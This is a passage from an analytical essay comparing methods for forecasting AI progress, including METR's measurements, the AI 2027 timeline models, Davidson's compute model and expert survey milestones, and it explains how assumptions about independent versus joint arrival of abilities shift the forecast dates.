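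Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration, but there may still have been some. Its 30% increase matches the bottom of METR's plausible range for Anthropic, which is 1.3 to 3 times. The companies may also really differ, since one that uses better agents, or uses them for more of its research, should gain more. These figures aren't enough to tell how much of the gap comes from real differences between the companies and how much comes from the different measures.

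Different measures can lead to opposite conclusions about progress, even at one company. OpenAI has published the perplexity of its models after pretraining, which measures how well they predict text. A perplexity of 8 means a model predicts about as well as if it were choosing among eight equally likely pieces of text. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that perplexity hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the finished models became far more capable. It then improved a lot between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

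Perplexity leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning, so looking only at pretraining would make it seem that OpenAI had stalled and then improved suddenly. Ord suspects that the shape of the graph comes from the way OpenAI measured it. AI's help with research may account for part of the later gains, but the graph can't show whether it does.

METR's speedrun study and its assessment of Anthropic are also compatible. The study tested older models working alone, whereas Anthropic's researchers use newer models as assistants. METR found that most of Anthropic's acceleration came from this assistance, although it saw signs that AI's independent contributions would soon grow. OpenAI's success rates, which Naam uses to argue that benchmarks exaggerate AI's abilities, also describe agents working alone. An agent that fails half its tasks could still greatly speed up a researcher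 who can spot the failures quickly.

The clearer disagreement is about what caused Google's gains. The October report credited investment and compute. A few weeks later, Kavukcuoglu gave a large share of the credit to self-improvement. The newer models might explain the change, but Google hasn't published figures to show whether they do.

### Whether faster research would reach the weak abilities

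Even if AI has doubled Anthropic's pace, it may not have removed any other bottleneck. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. AI was already improving quickly at those tasks. If faster research helps only with them, AI will improve much less at work that also needs judgment, and the gap between its strong and weak abilities will widen.

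Research judgment may be easier to train than other kinds of judgment because experiments can test it. A developer could ask a model which of two changes will speed up training, try both, and reward a correct answer. Each test would take a few minutes of computing for something like the speedrun, but would be extremely expensive for a leading model. AI might therefore become good at choosing small experiments before it becomes good at choosing large ones, and nobody knows how much of the skill would transfer from one to the other.

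An AI with good research judgment could look for ways to remove other limits, such as models' inability to keep learning after their release. Bottlenecks outside the algorithms would probably take longer to remove. Even in Cotra's hopeful example of legal work, someone would have to supply 10,000 real cases. More efficient algorithms can get more out of existing chips, but they wouldn't provide new chip factories or shorten the years that patients spend in a clinical trial.

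## What each view does to forecasts

Anyone who forecasts when AI will do a whole job, even by extending a single trend line, makes an assumption about whether the abilities AI still lacks will arrive together or one at a time.

### First and last arrivals

Suppose a job takes five abilities that AI still lacks. The wait for each follows an exponential distribution with an average of four years, so its chance of arriving in the next month never changes. If the five always arrive together, we should expect all of them after four years. If they arrive independently, any of the five can come first, so the average wait for the first is only 4/5 of a year. Four are then left, and the next takes another 4/4 of a year. With n abilities and an average wait of m, the expected date of the last is

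m × (1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/2 + 1)

| Abilities that have arrived | Expected wait if independent | Expected wait if always together |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.8 years | 4 years |
| Two | 1.8 years | 4 years |
| Three | 3.1 years | 4 years |
| Four | 5.1 years | 4 years |
| All five | 9.1 years | 4 years |

Each ability has the same average arrival date in both cases, but the chance of having all five within four years is 63% if they arrive together and 10% if they arrive independently.

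If each ability is useful on its own and the abilities arrive independently, users get the gains gradually over about nine years. In weakest-link work, which needs every ability, users get all the gains when the last one arrives.

The exponential distribution makes these differences large because it allows very long waits. If each ability were instead equally likely to arrive at any time between three and five years from now, we would expect the first after 3.3 years and the last after 4.7. Independence therefore causes a long delay to an all-round milestone only when each ability's arrival date is very uncertain.

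### Extending one trend

The simplest forecasts use one measure for everything. The forecaster extends its trend and picks a level that counts as the milestone.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) did this with METR's time horizon. The forecast supported AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates its own research and soon overtakes people. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that does all the coding of a leading company's best engineer, much faster and more cheaply. They started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a horizon of 1.5 months on METR's tasks would be enough, while Lifland's median estimate of the horizon needed was ten years.

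They also disagreed with many other forecasters about the shape of the trend. They gave a 40–45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last. In that case, infinitely many doublings would fit into 45 months, so the horizon would pass any target by the end of 2028. The table leaves out their other adjustments, such as AI's help with research.

| Horizon required | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
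|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years | April 2031 | April 2028 |

Lifland set his target so high because METR's tasks are tidier than real work. He thought a horizon of six months on real work would be enough, but he allowed for a 20-fold difference between that and the horizon on METR's tasks, partly because METR's timings don't come from the best people working under strong incentives. A forecast that seems to have only one dimension can therefore depend on an assumption about messy work.

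The forecast also depends on the period used to measure the trend. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. Going from a working week to a working year requires 5.6 doublings, which would take 25 months at the fastest of those rates, 39 at the slowest and 20 at METR's latest rate. Errors in measuring a single model matter less. METR puts them at roughly a factor of two in each direction, which moves the forecast by one doubling either way, although the errors have grown as models have become too capable for the tests.

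Forecasters also have to choose a scale. *General capability and capabilities generally* points out that if each extra hour of time horizon is an equal gain in ability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than all earlier AI progress combined. Hardly anyone believes that, so forecasters count doublings instead, but they have no theory showing that each doubling is an equal gain either. The essay adds that the ECI and the time horizon may have sped up in 2024 because of a shared flaw, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

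Another candidate is pretraining loss, which is closely related to OpenAI's published perplexity figures. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where the curve appears, calls loss a good way to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, although loss, like perplexity, leaves out reinforcement learning.

Erdil prefers to forecast from revenue, because customers pay only for abilities they can use. He estimated that people worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year for work they could do remotely, and asked in April 2025 when the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue would reach that level. It would take seven or eight years if revenue kept growing exponentially, but centuries if it stayed on the straight line it had followed since early 2023. Erdil thought the straight line was clearly too pessimistic, but he also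 expected the exponential growth to slow, because very fast revenue growth can end suddenly. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation. The slowdown he expected is one reason his median estimate for automating all remote work was about 20 years.

### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland and Jurkovic's other method, "benchmarks and gaps", makes the missing abilities explicit. It starts from RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research engineering tasks. They expected AI to match the best people on five of these tasks in about 2026, then added the months AI would need to gain each ability the benchmark leaves out. The table gives the median estimates, in months of progress at the 2024 pace. Two forecasters from the company FutureSearch supplied the last column.

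| What AI would still lack | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Handling very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or detailed instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Running several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Knowing a company's own specialised work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Being fast and cheap enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
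| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 43 | 33 | 75 |

The same method gave median dates of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. Much of the difference comes from their estimates for work without tests or detailed instructions, which range from three months to more than 18. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* illustrates FutureSearch's caution with the example of coordinating a team of agents. Even in one well-defined project, someone has to choose an approach, divide the work and combine the results.

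Adding the gaps assumes that AI closes them in sequence. If one general ability closed them all at once, the total would equal the largest gap, which for Lifland is 18 months, rather than the sum of 43 months. Lifland and Jurkovic defined each milestone as strictly harder than the one before, so some time must pass between them, but they shortened the later gaps where they expected earlier progress to help. For example, they thought running several projects would take little extra time because it overlaps with long tasks and large codebases.

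They also assumed that if one gap turns out to be hard, the others probably will too. This affects a total differently than it affected the earlier example of five arrivals. Suppose closing each of two gaps is equally likely to take two months or ten. The expected total is 12 months whether or not the gaps are related, but related gaps make very early and very late dates more likely. If the gaps are independent, the total is four months a quarter of the time and 20 months a quarter of the time. If they always match, each of those totals occurs half the time.

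The forecasters then shorten the total, because AI should speed up research before it automates coding. In December 2025 they disclosed that a programming error had exaggerated this effect and moved their median by about nine months. In May 2025, Lifland had already revised his date under this method from 2028 to 2030.

A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* objects that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so they discover new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. One respondent argues that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from real work than RE-Bench is, but concedes that people once thought chess required general intelligence. The "anything else" row partly addresses the objection, though nobody has a good way to estimate a gap they haven't thought of. Open-ended research may be a larger gap than Lifland and Jurkovic expected, since METR's staff found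 none of the models' evaluation designs useful.

### The AI 2027 authors' latest update

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, replaced these methods at the end of 2025. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the forecast date for full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before then. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reported a new date of 2034 for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work.

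By August 2026 the group preferred to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo estimated uplift at 2, expected the amount above 1 to double every five months, and thought an uplift of 20 would be enough to automate coding. The amount above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. After other adjustments, the three authors' medians ran from November 2027 to January 2030.

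The AI Futures Project's full model has a setting that controls whether AI becomes able to do all coding tasks at about the same level of capability, or whether a long tail of difficult tasks remains after AI can do most of them. This is close to the central question of whether abilities advance together or separately. Halstead suspected that honesty and sound judgment might become the bottleneck, in which case better technical skill would stop producing the same uplift.

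In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. They define this as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose AI. Mowshowitz quotes Lifland as saying that his earlier median was about 2030. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

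METR's study of Anthropic was their main reason. They estimated that AI had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Their most aggressive forecast from three months earlier had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by then. They then tried several ways to extend the new evidence.

| What they extended | Median or predicted date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's judgment about research, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
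| Anthropic's levels of research automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Staff estimates of uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Simulations that match METR's estimate for November | February 2027 |

These dates agree fairly well, but most of the methods depend on evidence from Anthropic, so they could all be wrong for the same reason. Anthropic also redacted much of that evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought METR's report was missing too much. Cotra, now at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needed more concrete evidence.

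The forecasts depend most on how good AI becomes at research judgment, which Lifland and colleagues treat as one of the last skills in which people stay ahead of AI. Halstead cites early results in which Claude Opus 5 matched experts at this on tasks with checkable answers. 2027 is a plausible date for the milestone if that skill transfers to research that nobody can check quickly. Otherwise, a straight-line extrapolation from checkable tasks will predict the milestone too early.

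An average pace can hide this kind of unevenness. In August, the group judged that the world was moving at 70–90% of the pace in AI 2027. But Second Thoughts noted that in an earlier version of the same scorecard, uplift was at only 17% of the predicted level while AI companies' revenue was at 80%. Benchmark scores and data centres accounted for much of the average. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought AI's effect on the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

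### Davidson's spread of compute

In 2023, Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy built a model that estimates takeoff speed from the gap in difficulty between easy and hard jobs. It ranks AI systems by effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Davidson asked how much more effective compute it would take to train an AI that can do every job than one that can do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value.

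Astral Codex Ten explains that the estimated size of the gap depends on which comparison one trusts. People with very different abilities have brains of similar size, which suggests that less than a tenfold increase in compute might be enough. But an earlier estimate put human-level AI at 10^35 operations, about 11 orders of magnitude above GPT-4, which allows for a gap of up to nine orders of magnitude. Davidson chose a range of one to nine, with the most weight around four.

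In Davidson's main scenario, effective compute grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, each order of magnitude in the gap takes a year to cross, so a gap of four takes four years and a gap of nine takes nine. AI's help with research shortens the main estimate to about three years. If every job needed the same amount of compute, AI would become able to do all of them at the same moment, without any jump in compute.

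Davidson's model also needs an assumption about how much the research tasks that AI can't do would hold back the rest. Davidson set ρ to −0.5 in the constant-elasticity function, which gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of two thirds. If AI did half of all research tasks in unlimited amounts and nothing else changed, research output would rise fourfold. If it did 90%, output would rise 100-fold. With the σ of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for tasks across the economy, the same changes would raise output only 1.3-fold and 2.7-fold. The speed of takeoff therefore depends heavily on σ, and Davidson had to take its value from other parts of the economy.

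This model combines parts of the rival views. It places all jobs on one scale, as if one general ability drove progress, but AI becomes able to do them at different points on that scale. The model can't represent a job that AI can't learn without data from real workplaces, because more compute alone would never be enough. Its dates also look wrong now. Davidson guessed that investors would start taking AI much more seriously around 2034 and that AI would be able to do every job by about 2043.

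Someone who expects no sudden jump can still expect very fast progress. Astral Codex Ten compares Davidson's takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down. Christiano argued for years that AI's usefulness would grow fairly continuously, but Mother Jones reports that, speaking for himself in November 2026, he saw a reasonable chance of a catastrophe within six months.

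### Naam's comparison with work inside companies

If benchmarks overstate the length of tasks AI can do at work, a forecast that extends them will give dates that are too early. Naam argued in November 2026 that they overstate it greatly, because he found that predicted 80% horizons were 33 times as long as internal ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. The horizons in the original AI 2027 scenario were more than 110 times as long as either company's internal figure.

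The difference is even larger at the leading edge of the trend. On 1 September, the extended trend gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which Naam put at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

Dividing a horizon by 133 removes about seven doublings, which would delay a forecast by 25 months at METR's latest rate. But if the ratio is growing, as Naam thinks, no fixed delay would be enough. Forecasters had anticipated part of the problem. Lifland, for example, made a 20-fold allowance for messy work, but it was also constant.

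Naam lists three objections to the comparison, one of which is that the ECI may be the wrong measure to convert into a time horizon. Small errors in the conversion can indeed multiply a horizon several times over. But AI 2027 gave its own horizons, and those were even further from the internal figures, so the ECI can't be the only cause of the discrepancy.

Another possible explanation is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, and says the company hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. A lead at Anthropic could explain part of the 133-fold gap, because that gap compares the best models from any company with what two companies measured. It can't explain the 33-fold gap, which compares OpenAI's models with their own predicted horizons.

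The objection about impossible tasks could matter more. Some requests at a company fail however good the agent is, perhaps because it lacks permission to open a file. If 15% of tasks are like this, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If success falls with task length as Hamilton found, with a k of 0.6, these impossible tasks make the 80% horizon almost nine times shorter, but the 50% horizon only about a third shorter. If 20% or more of the tasks were impossible, no agent could reliably reach 80%, even on the shortest tasks.

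Much of the gap at 80% could therefore come from impossible tasks rather than from AI being bad at real work. Impossible tasks would also help explain why OpenAI's agents improved a lot on long tasks while their 80% horizon hardly moved. But they would explain a growing gap only if they became more common or mattered more as agents improved. An employer might also say that dealing with a missing permission is part of the job. For a better comparison, people could attempt a sample of the same internal tasks, so that researchers could remove the ones nobody can do.

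### What counts as the milestone

Forecasts can also differ because they concern different things. Between April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, about both a narrow milestone and a broad one. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published that June, gives these medians:

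| Milestone | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 |
| AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, if this happens before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 |

To reach the broad milestone, AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Most of the panel also has to agree that such a system exists. The 2050 date applies only if the milestone is reached before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Including the other 20%, the chance of reaching it by 2050 is roughly 40%, and wouldn't pass 50% until the late 2050s.

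The word "every" may account for much of the 20-year difference. Suppose there are 100 occupations and AI masters each after an average of four years, with the same exponential waits as before. If the dates are independent, AI masters half of the occupations after about 2.8 years and 90 of them after nine, but all 100 only after about 21. Leaving out the last ten would bring the milestone forward by more than 11 years, but would make no difference if AI mastered all 100 at the same time.

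The narrow forecast already looks too cautious. The panel expected the longest 80% horizon to be between three and four hours at the end of 2026, and Mythos Preview passed three hours before the survey closed. If recent models have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, and that is still 4 to 10 times as long as their 80% horizon, their 80% horizon is four to ten hours. AI may therefore have reached in 2026 the 80% horizon that the median expert expected in 2030.

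We can't tell from that error how far to move the broad date. If the same ability drives both milestones, AI that is four years early at software should be early at most other occupations too, but fast progress in software is weak evidence about the last few occupations if each has its own limit. Lifland and colleagues expect a short gap between automating AI research and automating white-collar work because they think an automated AI researcher could quickly remove the remaining limits. The panel gave its dates before METR's study of Anthropic came out, so we don't know how many panel members would now agree.
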